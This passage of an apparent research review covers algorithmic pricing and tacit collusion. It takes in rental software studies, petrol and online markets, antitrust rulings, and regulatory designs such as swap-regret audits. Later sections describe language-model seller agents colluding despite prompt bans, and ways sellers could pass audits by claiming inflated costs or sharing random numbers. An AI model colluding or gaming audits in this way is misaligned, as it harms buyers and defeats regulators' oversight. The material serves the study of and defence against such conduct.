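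Shaki and colleagues avoid the dispute between causal and evidential reasoning by treating the guidance provider as a single decision-maker instead of having each copy reason about the others. Separate owners cannot do this, and they also have a reason to make their agents look more alike than they are. The main difficulty with similarity-based cooperation is therefore finding a measure of similarity that reflects how agents will act in the situation at hand. Two pricing agents may run on the same model with prompts that differ only in one sentence instructing one of them to undercut.

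## Real markets where many sellers use pricing software

The American apartment market is the clearest real case of many sellers following common pricing software. Thousands of companies rent out similar apartments in the same cities, and many use a program that recommends rents. Until 2017 the two dominant products were RealPage's YieldStar and Lease Rent Options (LRO), from a rival called Rainmaker. RealPage then bought LRO, which gave it over 95% of the landlords using such software.

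Calder-Wang and Kim (2026), in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, studied yearly rents and occupancy in American apartment buildings from 2005 to 2019. They used conference surveys, press releases and social media to work out who used which pricing software and when they started. By 2019 their data covered 37,216 buildings in 50 metropolitan areas. A quarter of these buildings, containing 34% of the apartments, used pricing software.

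Pricing software can be much more concentrated than apartment ownership. The usual measure of concentration is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of firms' percentage market shares. American regulators call a market highly concentrated when its index is above 1,800. Calder-Wang and Kim found that the index for apartment owners was below 80, the level 125 equal owners would produce, in the ten cities they examined most closely. For pricing software in Seattle, the index approached 3,000, as it would with just over three equal firms.

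### Better forecasts or higher markups

Pricing software can change rents by helping landlords respond faster to demand, or by recommending rents that maximise its users' combined profit. Calder-Wang and Kim call the second coordination, but they use the word only for a pattern in prices and do not claim that landlords agreed on anything.

A study of rental pricing software first compared buildings with and without it in the same city and quality band. During the recession of 2008–2010, landlords with software charged less than the others and filled more of their flats. Coordination would have raised rents and left more flats empty, so this is good evidence that the software made rents more responsive to market conditions. In the recovery of 2014–2016, landlords with software charged more and had more empty flats, as expected under either coordination or more responsive pricing.

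They then compared software users in different neighbourhoods. Where more neighbouring buildings used the same product, rents were higher and occupancy was lower, while the share using the other product had no significant effect. If the software only improved responses to demand, rents and occupancy should have moved in the same direction. This pattern suggests coordination, but unobserved differences in costs could also produce it.

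To account for costs, Calder-Wang and Kim estimated how renters in the ten cities choose among flats. A typical building loses 3.26% of its tenants if its rent rises by 1%, but if rents rise by 1% at all the apartment buildings in the data, they lose only 1.30%. A profit-maximising landlord's markup, as a share of rent, is one divided by this sensitivity. A rent of $1,500 therefore implies a cost of about $1,040 if each landlord sets rents independently, and about $350 if all the landlords set them together.

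The same rents thus imply different costs depending on how we assume landlords set rents. Calder-Wang and Kim checked which implied costs were more plausible. A landlord can charge a higher markup on a building with few close substitutes nearby, but the building should not cost more to run. If the costs implied by an assumption vary with the number of close substitutes, that assumption is probably wrong.

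For 2009–2017, joint profit maximisation among users of each product fit the data significantly better than individual profit maximisation, with test statistics of 2.93 for RealPage and 2.67 for LRO (anything above 1.96 is significant). There was no significant evidence of coordination between users of different products. After the merger, the result for full coordination among all RealPage customers was also insignificant, perhaps because RealPage kept the two systems separate.

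Calder-Wang and Kim estimate that the extra markup in 2019 averaged $25 a month per flat. Across the 4.2 million flats that RealPage's figures imply, this comes to $105 million a month, or about $1.26 billion a year. They give an annual total of $1.5 billion, which doesn't match their monthly total. They regard their estimate as a lower bound because it leaves out any rent rises by competing landlords without the software.

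The study has several weaknesses. The rents are annual and stop in 2019, and the records give only each building's manager in 2019, so some buildings may be counted as using the software before they did. The test also compares only the models it is given, so the model that does best may still be wrong. Most importantly, the researchers couldn't see the software. RealPage has said that it uses pooled rent data to estimate how demand responds to price, but it is not publicly known whether RealPage calculated that response for one building or for all its customers together.

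The White House Council of Economic Advisers gave a higher estimate in *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024), putting the cost of coordination at about $70 a month per affected flat. This estimate is not independent of Calder-Wang and Kim's, because the *Appendix for CEA Issue Brief* (2024) takes its demand estimates from an earlier version of their paper, which they have since revised. The Council also calculated what coordination would cost without testing whether landlords coordinated.

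In *Apartment Competition and the RealPage Case*, Doane, Froeb and two colleagues put the published estimate of the effect on rents at roughly 1.5% and argue that landlords gain little from coordinating. American apartments were 94.3% full in February 2026. Full buildings can't take in tenants who leave a neighbouring building over a rent rise, so each landlord can already charge a high rent without coordinating. Doane and colleagues also argue that sharing occupancy data can intensify competition, because landlords would cut rents when they saw that rivals had empty apartments. Two of the four have consulted on algorithmic price-fixing cases. The paper's argument may explain why the effect is small, but 1.5% of rent across millions of apartments is still a lot of money.

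### Petrol stations

Germany's petrol stations are a better place to look for software that has learned not to undercut rivals, because they change prices often and can see what their rivals charge. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied these stations after pricing software became widely available in 2017. No public list shows which stations bought the software, so the researchers treated sudden changes in a station's behaviour, such as how often it changed its prices, as signs of adoption.

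Gas stations that adopt pricing software may differ from other stations in ways that also affect their margins. To account for this, Assad and colleagues predicted which stations would adopt the software from decisions made at brand headquarters, which should depend little on conditions around any one station.

In a 2020 working paper, Assad and colleagues reported that adopting pricing software raised margins by 9% at gas stations with local rivals and had no effect at those without. In markets with two stations, margins did not change when only one adopted the software, but rose by 28% when both did. If the software had only improved forecasts or cut costs, isolated stations should have gained too. Margins took about a year to start rising, which would fit programs that gradually learned not to undercut each other.

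Keppo and colleagues interpret the published results as showing that margins rise only when all local competitors adopt pricing software. If that were true everywhere, larger markets would be much safer from collusion. For example, if each station independently had a 50% chance of adopting, all of them would adopt in 25% of two-station markets but in only 0.1% of ten-station markets. However, results from very small markets cannot show whether nine adopters out of ten would be enough to raise margins.

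In the rental study, landlords' markups appeared to rise even when only a minority of flats used the software, as the theory of coalitions predicts for sellers of differentiated products. Petrol, by contrast, is nearly identical from one station to the next, so a single station that keeps its price low can take many of its neighbours' customers.

The petrol study also leaves open whether each program learned separately to avoid undercutting rivals. Clark and Ershov (2023), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, raise the possibility that a shared software supplier acts as a hub, coordinating the stations that use its software. A sudden change in a station's pricing may show that it has bought software, but not which supplier it bought from.

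### Online shops and platforms

Many online sellers use *repricers*, programs that set a price by a fixed rule based on rivals' prices. Most repricers do not learn, as Calder-Wang and Kim point out. Leon Musolff's *Algorithmic Pricing Facilitates Tacit Collusion* (2022) found that automation at first lowered prices on Amazon, as sellers undercut one another. But some sellers then used rules that periodically raised their price, often at night when few people were buying, to get rivals to raise theirs too. The evidence comes from sellers that used repricing software, who may not be typical of the whole marketplace.

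In *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (2023), Zach Brown and Alexander MacKay studied hourly prices for allergy medicines at five large American online retailers. Some could change prices within hours, while others changed them weekly. A slow retailer gains little from a price cut if a faster rival will respond almost at once, so it keeps its price higher, and the faster rival can then charge more too. Their model implied prices about 5% higher than if the retailers had set prices simultaneously. This figure depends on the model because Brown and MacKay could not observe the same retailers without pricing algorithms.

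People who rent out a spare flat or drive a car through a platform are the real sellers closest to the negligible agents of theory. Airbnb has offered its hosts an automatic pricing tool since 2015. Zhang, Mehta and colleagues (2021) compared hosts who adopted it with hosts who did not, using more than 9,000 properties in seven American cities. Adoption lowered the average nightly price by 5.7% and raised hosts' revenue by 8.6%. The hosts chose whether to adopt, so unmeasured differences between them may explain part of the result. The study also compares hosts within the same market, so it would miss a change that affected every host's price.

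Lower prices are plausible because Airbnb earns a percentage of each booking and does not pay for cleaning or repairs. Suppose demand is 1 − *p* and each stay costs the host 0.4. The hosts' combined profit is highest at a price of 0.7, but their revenue, and so Airbnb's commission, is highest at 0.5. A platform that controls every price may therefore prefer lower prices than the sellers would choose together, though 0.5 is still above the competitive price of 0.4.

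Ride-hailing companies set the fare themselves, and their drivers have sometimes responded by forming coalitions. In 2019 the television station WJLA reported that drivers at an airport near Washington were switching off their apps together for a minute or two. The software detected a shortage of cars, which one driver logging off would not have caused, and raised fares. The drivers then switched their apps back on.

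### When common software becomes an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, but it does not forbid high prices in themselves. If two petrol stations use separate programs that learn to avoid undercutting, the stations may never have communicated or promised anything, and each may only be responding to the prices it sees. A court would struggle to find an agreement between them.

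When sellers use the same pricing software, there is more evidence of a possible agreement to examine, including contracts, sales pitches and shared data. Sellers may also know that their competitors use the same product. According to Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Implications of Algorithmic Pricing* (2025), American antitrust agencies have argued that a vendor's invitation to act collectively can lead to an agreement if competitors accept it by signing up. They also argued that competitors could break the law this way even if they did not always charge the recommended price.

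Courts have accepted only part of this argument. In *Gibson v. Cendyn Group*, hotel guests sued several Las Vegas hotels that used the same price-recommendation software. According to Inside Class Actions' *Ninth Circuit Rejects Vegas Hotel Algorithmic Price Fixing Claims* (2025), a Nevada court rejected their claims that the hotels had conspired with one another and that the hotels' separate licences with the vendor together restrained trade. The guests dropped the conspiracy claim on appeal, so the Ninth Circuit ruled only on the licences. In August 2025 it held that competitors do not break the law merely by each buying the same software.

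The ruling is narrower than it may sound. The guests did not claim that the software pooled the hotels' confidential data, and the Ninth Circuit's *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC* states that hotels would undoubtedly break the law if they agreed among themselves to follow the recommendations. The American Antitrust Institute, an advocacy group, still considers the ruling too broad, arguing in *AAI Asks En Banc Ninth Circuit to Reconsider Panel's Algorithmic Collusion Opinion* that the court has exempted a whole category of agreements from scrutiny.

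The renters' case against RealPage and about 50 large landlords got further, largely because the landlords had given RealPage private data knowing that it would use their competitors' data too. The court let the claims proceed, but not under the rule that makes ordinary price-fixing automatically illegal. *Algorithmic Pricing, Rising Rents, and the Future of Antitrust Law* (2026) lists the court's reasons, including that landlords joined at different times, did not communicate directly and did not fully delegate their pricing. The renters would therefore have had to show that the arrangement harmed competition on balance, which is harder and more expensive to prove.

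The case ended in settlements before trial. A court approved payments of nearly $360 million to renters (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). If Calder-Wang and Kim's estimate for 2019 applied throughout the roughly seven years the settlements cover, the extra markups would total about $8.9 billion, and the payments would be about 4% of that. The settling companies denied wrongdoing, and no court decided whether the software had raised rents.

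### What RealPage may now do

The US Justice Department sued RealPage separately in August 2024. The two sides settled in November 2025, and a judge approved the deal, according to a May 2026 report (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). RealPage denied any wrongdoing and said the settlement confirmed that its product changes were legal.

The Justice Department's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) mainly restricts which data RealPage may use. When the software calculates a rent, it may not use other owners' private data, apart from a limited exception for properties with little history of their own. RealPage may train its models on other owners' private data only if the data are at least 12 months old and do not come from current leases. The models may not identify local effects in areas smaller than a state. RealPage may still use public information, such as advertised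 rents.

Other terms restrict the recommendations. The software may not lower the number of flats a landlord aims to let, which would directly restrict supply. If it limits how far a rent may fall in a day, it must limit rises equally. RealPage may not reward landlords for accepting its recommendations or make them difficult to reject. When RealPage has to invent a demand curve for a property with too little data, it may not use the same curve for different owners in one metropolitan area. The last rule addresses a kind of correlated error that can raise prices without any agreement.

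A court-appointed monitor will check compliance. But the terms do not explicitly require the software to maximise each owner's profit separately, though that objective could matter more than the data the software uses.

The department has also settled with landlords. Its *Proposed Final Judgment* (2026) for Willow Bridge, one of the largest apartment managers, forbids the company from agreeing with other landlords, "expressly or tacitly", to use a particular pricing product. Such an agreement is close to the kind that the Ninth Circuit had said would be illegal. State and city cases have also continued. In September 2026 the District of Columbia settled with two more landlords for $9.3 million, as Law360 reported in *DC Inks $9.3M Deals With 2 More Landlords In RealPage Case*.

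### New York, California and Europe

Some states have made it easier to challenge the use of shared pricing software. A New York law that took effect in December 2025 forbids landlords from knowingly or recklessly setting rents based on recommendations from software that collects data from several owners. Prosecutors do not have to prove separately that the landlords agreed with one another. According to Doane and colleagues, RealPage has challenged the law on constitutional grounds.

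California's law took effect in January 2026 and covers all industries. It applies to pricing methods that two or more businesses use and that draw on competitors' data. The law allows such methods in general, but forbids using them as part of an anticompetitive agreement or coercing anyone to adopt the recommended price. It also helps lawsuits survive an early motion to dismiss, because complaints no longer have to contain facts that tend to rule out independent action.

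European Union law forbids "concerted practices" as well as agreements, so competitors can break it by knowingly cooperating without a formal deal. Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, an algorithm is under the control of the firm that uses it, so the firm can't escape liability by blaming the program. The guidelines also warn that competitors who feed sensitive data into a shared pricing tool may be exchanging information illegally.

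In *Eturas* (2016), the EU's highest court considered a case about Lithuanian travel agencies that shared a booking system. The system's operator sent them a message announcing a 3% cap on online discounts, then built the cap into the system. The court held that agencies that knew of the message could be presumed to have taken part in collusion unless they distanced themselves from it, for example by objecting publicly. It also held that sending the message was not enough to prove that an agency had read it.

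European law prohibits some silent cooperation between firms through a shared system. But it still allows firms to adapt independently to what they see their competitors doing, so firms whose programs separately learn to keep prices high remain difficult to prosecute in Europe too.

### Software, information or learned restraint

The field studies give reasonable evidence that pricing software has raised some prices, but they can't establish why. A vendor may recommend rents that maximise its clients' combined profit. Its pooled data may instead give landlords the same estimate of demand, which can change rents even if each landlord acts only in its own interest. Or separate programs may have learned that undercutting is unprofitable.

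In the rent study, Calder-Wang and Kim know which pricing product each landlord used, but they have only one rent a year, so they could not see whether neighbours punished a landlord for cutting its rent. In the petrol study, Assad and colleagues have frequent prices but not the software vendors' names.

In the rental study, neighbours mattered only if they used the same product. This is some evidence against learned restraint, which could develop just as easily between users of different products. The finding does not distinguish a shared objective from shared data or shared errors. For instance, a vendor might test rents across whole groups of buildings, as Calder-Wang and Kim suggest, and this would have the same effect as the citywide test described earlier.

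Rents may be high even when landlords don't share a software vendor. Baek and colleagues also simulated landlords in the Boston area using their model, in which sellers ignore their rivals. Rents often ended above the competitive benchmark, and the effect appeared fairly quickly. The simulations used Calder-Wang and Kim's demand estimates, so they show what could happen in such a market, not what Boston's landlords did.

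In *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*, Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026) are trying to separate the effects of shared information from those of collusion. For any set of rents, they calculate the range of costs that would be consistent with landlords acting independently, however much information they shared. If landlords' true costs lay outside that range, shared information could not explain the rents. The work is still preliminary, and even a clear result would not distinguish landlords who fear punishment from those who follow a vendor's advice.

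The RealPage settlement may provide a better test, because it cuts off most of the shared private data while leaving the common software in place. If rents fell in neighbourhoods where many landlords use RealPage, compared with similar neighbourhoods where few do, the shared data would be a likely cause of the earlier, higher rents. If they did not fall, the software's objective or what it had learned would become more likely causes. But the settlement also changes several other features, so the comparison would not be conclusive without the company's internal records.

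## Rules and designs that limit joint market power

The RealPage settlement limits what data rental software may use, but not how it sets rents. Courts have been wary of going further. In a 1988 case Stephen Breyer, then an appeals judge, asked how anyone could order a firm to set prices without regard to its competitors' likely reactions. A manager could hardly follow such an order, but a designer can make a pricing program comply by controlling what it learns from.

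### Restricting how sellers learn

A regulator could require pricing programs to have no swap regret, meaning that a seller could not have earned more by replacing every use of one price with another. If every seller of identical goods complies, even a small market becomes competitive.

Ordinary regret, which compares a seller's profit only with what the best single price would have earned, is too weak a standard to prevent high prices. Nisan and Zerah (2026) prove in *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* that two sellers can meet it while charging prices as high as they like. Suppose two sellers in a logit market have zero costs, every buyer must buy from one of them, and the Nash price is 2. Both sellers charge 10 in 99% of rounds, and both charge 1,000 in the rest. Each earns 9.95 per round on average, slightly more than any single price would have earned. But in the rounds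 at 10, each earns 5 and could have earned 7.05 by charging 8 while the other stayed at 10. Both therefore have high swap regret, which measures the gain from replacing each price with a better one wherever it was charged.

Nisan and Zerah propose a standard that more programs can meet. A *domination-avoiding* program almost stops using a price once some other price has earned more in nearly every round so far. When two such programs compete, they drop the highest prices first, because a lower price earns more whatever the rival charges. Once both have dropped those, the next-highest prices become inferior too. In the standard two-seller logit market, this process ends within two grid steps of the Nash price, even if both sellers use the same program or remember past prices. The result doesn't apply to Q-learning sellers, because they also take future profits into account.

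The elimination process applies to any number of players, but Nisan and Zerah's proof that it leads to the Nash price covers only two logit sellers. The process gives much less protection in a large Cournot market. With *a* − *c* = 1, it removes outputs above 0.5, the monopoly output, because no seller gains by producing more than that. With three or more sellers, it removes nothing else. A seller's best output is 0.5 if its rivals produce nothing and zero if two of them produce 0.5 each, so every output in between is a best response to some combination of rivals' outputs. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out joint monopoly among a hundred sellers.

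### High prices without threats

A rule that covers only some sellers can also fail. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) studies two sellers with no costs that compete for one sale per round at prices up to 1. One uses a no-regret program. The other draws its prices at random from a fixed distribution, whatever its rival does, so it cannot make threats.

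If the random seller draws its price evenly from 0 to 1, a price *p* undercuts it with probability 1 − *p*. The no-regret seller does best at 0.5 and earns 0.25, while the random seller earns 0.125. Buyers pay 0.375 on average, although the Nash price is close to zero. The random seller can earn more by pricing above *p* with probability 1/(*ep*), for every *p* between 1/*e* (about 0.37) and 1. The no-regret seller then earns about 0.37 at any price in that range, and a slight adjustment to the random seller's distribution makes a price near 1 the no-regret seller's best choice. Each seller earns about 0.37, and buyers pay about 0.74.

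If the learning seller has no swap regret, neither seller can gain more than a vanishing amount by switching to any other program, so the arrangement is an equilibrium. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues conclude that economists may need to stop treating threats as essential to collusion.

Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025) reply in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* that the random seller would fail a test for swap regret. Its rival charges almost 1 in every round, so the random seller could apparently have earned almost 1 by always charging slightly less. The rival, a no-regret seller, would soon have responded to such a change, but swap regret is calculated as if its prices would have stayed the same. *Revisiting the Bertrand Paradox via Equilibrium Analysis of No-regret Learners* (2026) likewise finds that prices fall when both sellers have low swap regret but may stay high when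 only one does.

The exception matters less as more sellers comply. If nine sellers out of ten comply, Collina and colleagues' bound for several no-regret sellers limits the average price to 0.3% of the maximum. However, the bound assumes that each of these sellers could serve the whole market.

### Auditing sellers' records

A regulator also needs a way to check compliance. Reading the code of a neural network reveals little about the prices it will set, and a program could behave differently in a test than in the market, as Volkswagen's cars did in emissions tests. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) proposes testing the records a program produces during actual use. In each round, the program logs the probability it gave to each price, the price it drew and the resulting sales.

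The auditor has to estimate what other prices would have sold. If a program gave the price 0.60 a 5% chance, drew it and sold one unit, the auditor counts 20 units for 0.60 in that round. In rounds when the program drew another price, the auditor counts none. These estimates are right on average, and the auditor uses them to check whether replacing one price with another would have raised profit. To make this possible, a seller must sometimes try every price. With *k* possible prices up to a maximum of *P*, each with a probability of at least π in every round, the number of rounds that guarantees a margin of error ε with confidence 1 − α is

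*T* = 2 ln(2*k*²/α) × (*kP*/ε)² × (1/π + 1)²

This comes to 6.8 billion rounds with ten prices, a 1% chance of each, a margin of 5% of the maximum price and 95% confidence. The audit would take over 200 years at one round per second. The formula gives a sufficient number of rounds, so fewer may be enough, but Hartline and colleagues accept that the method best suits online markets with very many transactions. Their 2025 version assumes the worst about prices that sellers never tried, so it no longer requires them to try every price.

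The number of sellers does not appear in the formula, but small sellers are harder to audit. If each round brings one buyer to a market of a hundred similar sellers, each seller's profit is about a hundredth of the total. To detect the same proportional gain, the auditor needs a margin a hundred times smaller, which takes 10,000 times as many rounds.

A seller can also pass the audit by appearing to have higher costs. Suppose its demand is 1 − *p*, given its rivals' prices, and its unit cost is 0.1. Its most profitable price is 0.55, but it would be 0.65 if the unit cost were 0.3, so an auditor who considers that cost plausible has to accept a price of 0.65. In simulations by Hartline and colleagues, Q-learning sellers with high prices failed when the auditor knew their costs fairly precisely and passed when the auditor allowed for costs far above the true ones.

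### Correlation that an audit can miss

The audit deliberately permits correlated prices. Hotels in a business district all charge more on weekdays because demand is higher, and Hartline and colleagues do not consider this collusion. The audit therefore allows a common source to advise every seller in a market, as long as its advice is close to the best for each seller separately.

Whether a test of outputs detects joint market power depends on how much regret it tolerates. In the invented market with five sources, a seller could gain only 3% by ignoring its source's advice. A test that tolerated this much regret would pass every seller, even though together they capture almost half of the extra profit from joint monopoly. A stricter limit would catch them, but halving the margin of error quadruples the data required.

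The estimates also assume that rivals' prices do not depend on the seller's own random draw. If a vendor gave all its clients the same random numbers, their prices would rise and fall together. The auditor would then make the same mistake as sellers whose price tests coincide, and the joint-monopoly price would look like each seller's best choice. To prevent this, a regulator would have to require separate random numbers for each seller and proof that sellers used them.

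*Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a related problem in auctions where the highest bidder pays its bid. If two bidders each draw a bid uniformly between 0 and 1, the seller receives 2/3 on average when the draws are independent, but only 1/2 when they are always identical. Each bidder's own record looks the same in both cases, so no test of that record alone can distinguish them. In simulations, coordinated bidders had no more swap regret than honest bidders whose bids varied as much for reasons the auditor couldn't explain, though the paper doesn't prove that this always holds.

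Comparing bidders would show that their bids are correlated, but not why. In 24 days of auctions for the right to assemble blocks of transactions on the Ethereum blockchain, bids were already so correlated that a test with a 5% false-alarm rate could flag only pairs with a correlation above 0.5 to 0.8. By comparison, the unexplained parts of two bidders' bids had an average correlation of only 0.053 when the bidders ran on the same language model, and practically zero when they ran on different models.

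Xu and colleagues recommend that regulators count independent decision-makers instead of trying to prove a conspiracy. In the Ethereum data, 40 bidding identities belonged to 23 operators, and grouping them by operator made the usual concentration index about three and a half times as high. This approach suits markets with many small sellers because it would show when thousands of them rely on a few sources. But it can't show whether a source maximises its clients' combined profit.

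### Steering buyers towards lower prices

A platform can reward price cuts by showing cheaper sellers to more buyers. Keppo and colleagues include this among several remedies platforms could adopt. In *Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms* (2023), Justin Johnson, Andrew Rhodes and Matthijs Wildenbeest found that this steering can lower prices in theory even when sellers are extremely patient. Simple steering rules were less reliable with Q-learning sellers, and the platform sometimes had to consider past prices to stop sellers from sharing out the extra demand.

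Steering hurts some buyers when products differ, because they no longer see the version they like best. In the four-seller logit market, the formulas imply that showing one product instead of four hurts buyers as much as a price rise of 0.35. If the sellers were at the joint-monopoly price of 2.05, buyers would gain from steering only if it brought the price below about 1.71. If the sellers were at the Nash price of 1.33, buyers would lose even if the price fell to cost.

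Steering buyers toward cheaper sellers can make undercutting much more attractive in a large market, since a seller with 1% of buyers may be able to win most of them. The seller must have the capacity to serve them, though, and a host with one spare flat can't take in most of a city's visitors, however prominently a platform displays the listing. Steering also does little if every seller gets pricing advice from the same source, because that source can give them all the same price. With several sources, steering gives each one a reason to undercut the others. The platform must also want lower prices, which depends on how it earns its commission.

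### Limits on data and speed

Hiding rivals' past prices makes it harder for sellers to punish price cuts. In Keppo and colleagues' experiment, hiding them from just one seller weakened collusion. Conjeaud and colleagues modelled sellers that update prices at different times and found that collusion depends strongly on what the programs take into account, so they also favour limits on data.

Hiding rivals' prices from sellers can worsen estimation errors that raise prices without punishment. Sellers whose price tests coincide can correct their estimates only if they see rivals' prices. Wu and Zeevi show, for any number of sellers, that losses from learning fade only if every seller takes its rivals into account. In a market of a thousand sellers, where punishment is already difficult, hiding prices could do more harm than good. Hiding prices is also impractical if buyers need to see them,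 though a regulator could still prevent a common vendor from getting sellers' private sales data.

Limits on how often sellers can reprice give them more time to profit from a price cut before rivals respond. But if observation is exact, trigger strategies could still sustain collusion among tens of thousands of sellers that reprice only once a day. Slower repricing also hurts buyers when demand falls, because it delays price cuts; during a recession, American landlords with pricing software charged less than others. A speed limit should avoid making everyone reprice at the same hour, because sellers would then test prices at the same time.

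### Mechanisms that resist groups

A buyer or platform that sets the rules of trade can try to make joint misreporting unprofitable. Top trading cycles, the house-exchange rule described earlier, is *group strategy-proof*, meaning that no group can misreport in a way that helps one member without hurting another. This guarantee does not cover side payments. Hagen (2023), in *Collusion-proof mechanisms for multi-unit procurement*, calls a mechanism *reallocation-proof* if groups can't gain even by exchanging money and goods.

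Hagen studies a buyer who purchases identical units from suppliers with rising costs. The only reallocation-proof mechanism offers every supplier the same fixed price per unit, possibly with lump-sum payments, and lets each choose how much to sell. If one supplier's report could change another's price, the second could bribe the first to lie. If two suppliers faced different prices, the one with the higher price could sell more units and pay the other to make them.

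A fixed price works for any number of suppliers, even if they all follow one program, but the buyer no longer controls the quantity. A car manufacturer that needs 1,000 wheel bearings might receive 5,000, or none if the price is too low. And if the manufacturer raises next year's price whenever it receives too few, the suppliers can jointly supply less this year to get the higher price.

If suppliers can't make side payments, a buyer can make the price depend on how many of them take part. Suppose the buyer sets prices of 4, 6 and 9 for one, two and three participating suppliers, and first offers all three 9. If one refuses to sell any units, the buyer offers the other two 6, and if another drops out, the buyer offers the last one 4. A supplier whose first unit costs 10 to produce could keep the price at 9 by accepting anyway, but it would lose money. The other two would earn 3 more on every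 unit than at a price of 6, so they could easily compensate it if side payments were possible.

Hagen proves that, even without side payments, no group strategy-proof mechanism can guarantee that a given quantity comes from the cheapest suppliers. If suppliers are free to refuse, such a mechanism may also leave the buyer with nothing. When suppliers' costs are independent draws from the same distribution, a buyer that values every unit equally gains nothing by using several prices instead of one.

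Andrew Goldberg and Jason Hartline proposed limiting the guarantee against collusion to small groups. A mechanism is *t-truthful* if no coalition of up to *t* bidders can profit by misreporting, even with payments among its members. With *t* = 10, this protects an auction against rings of up to 10 bidders, but not against 300 bidders that use the same software.

In *Collusion-Resistant Auction Design using Side Information*, Kudva, Dowling and Aswani (2025) try to deal with larger groups by predicting who is colluding. In a standard auction of two identical items, winners pay the highest losing bid. If four bidders value an item at 10, 9, 8 and 1, the price is 8. If the top three collude, the third can bid zero, which cuts the price to 1. A fixed price prevents this, but colluders can still bid for items they don't want to pass them to other colluders, which leaves fewer for everyone else.

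In this auction, a machine-learning program labels each bidder as honest or colluding. The auctioneer sets one price using only the lower bids from bidders labelled honest, so that no winner affects the price it pays. Bidders labelled honest buy first, and the others can buy any remaining items at the same price. Neither an honest bidder nor the coalition can gain by lying if the labels are correct. Mislabelling an honest bidder as a colluder does more damage than missing a colluder.

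Shared bidding software is hard to use as evidence of collusion. Many users of the same program may be bidding only for themselves, and an auctioneer who treated them all as colluders would be making a more damaging mistake than missing some who do collude. And if nearly everyone uses the program, too few other bidders remain to set a sensible price.

### Instructions and outside enforcement

In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues found that outside enforcement reduced collusion between language-model sellers, but telling the sellers not to collude, the simplest remedy, did not. They used a Cournot market where two firms sell two products and can gain by each leaving one product to the other. They compared sellers without restrictions, sellers whose prompts prohibited collusion, and sellers subject to an outside system that applied published rules during the game and kept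 a permanent log. According to Lee's summary, each condition had 90 runs, with pairs of models from the same company and from different ones.

Keppo and colleagues, by contrast, found that GPT-5-mini sellers responded to instructions to avoid collusion. The two studies used different markets and prompts, so they don't necessarily conflict. A general ban may fail if a model doesn't recognise its behaviour as collusion, but instructions about particular prices are easier to follow. In Fish and colleagues' experiments, prices fell when sellers were reminded that they would sell more at lower prices.

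Instructions are easy to extend to thousands of sellers, but the owners who write the prompts may profit from leaving them out. An outside enforcer doesn't depend on the owners' goodwill, but it needs a way to identify violations. Spotting two firms that divide two products between them is much easier than judging whether a thousand sellers that opened at the same high price broke a rule. Penalising the seller that leads a price increase could also miss the main beneficiaries, since in Lee's markets the leader's rivals often earned more than the leader.

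If thousands of sellers use the same model, its provider could change their behaviour at once, for example by training the model to choose the best price for each seller separately. That would also remove the need to trust each owner's prompt. But any training mistake would reach every seller too, so the provider would have to test the new version across a whole market, where a shared error would affect the price.
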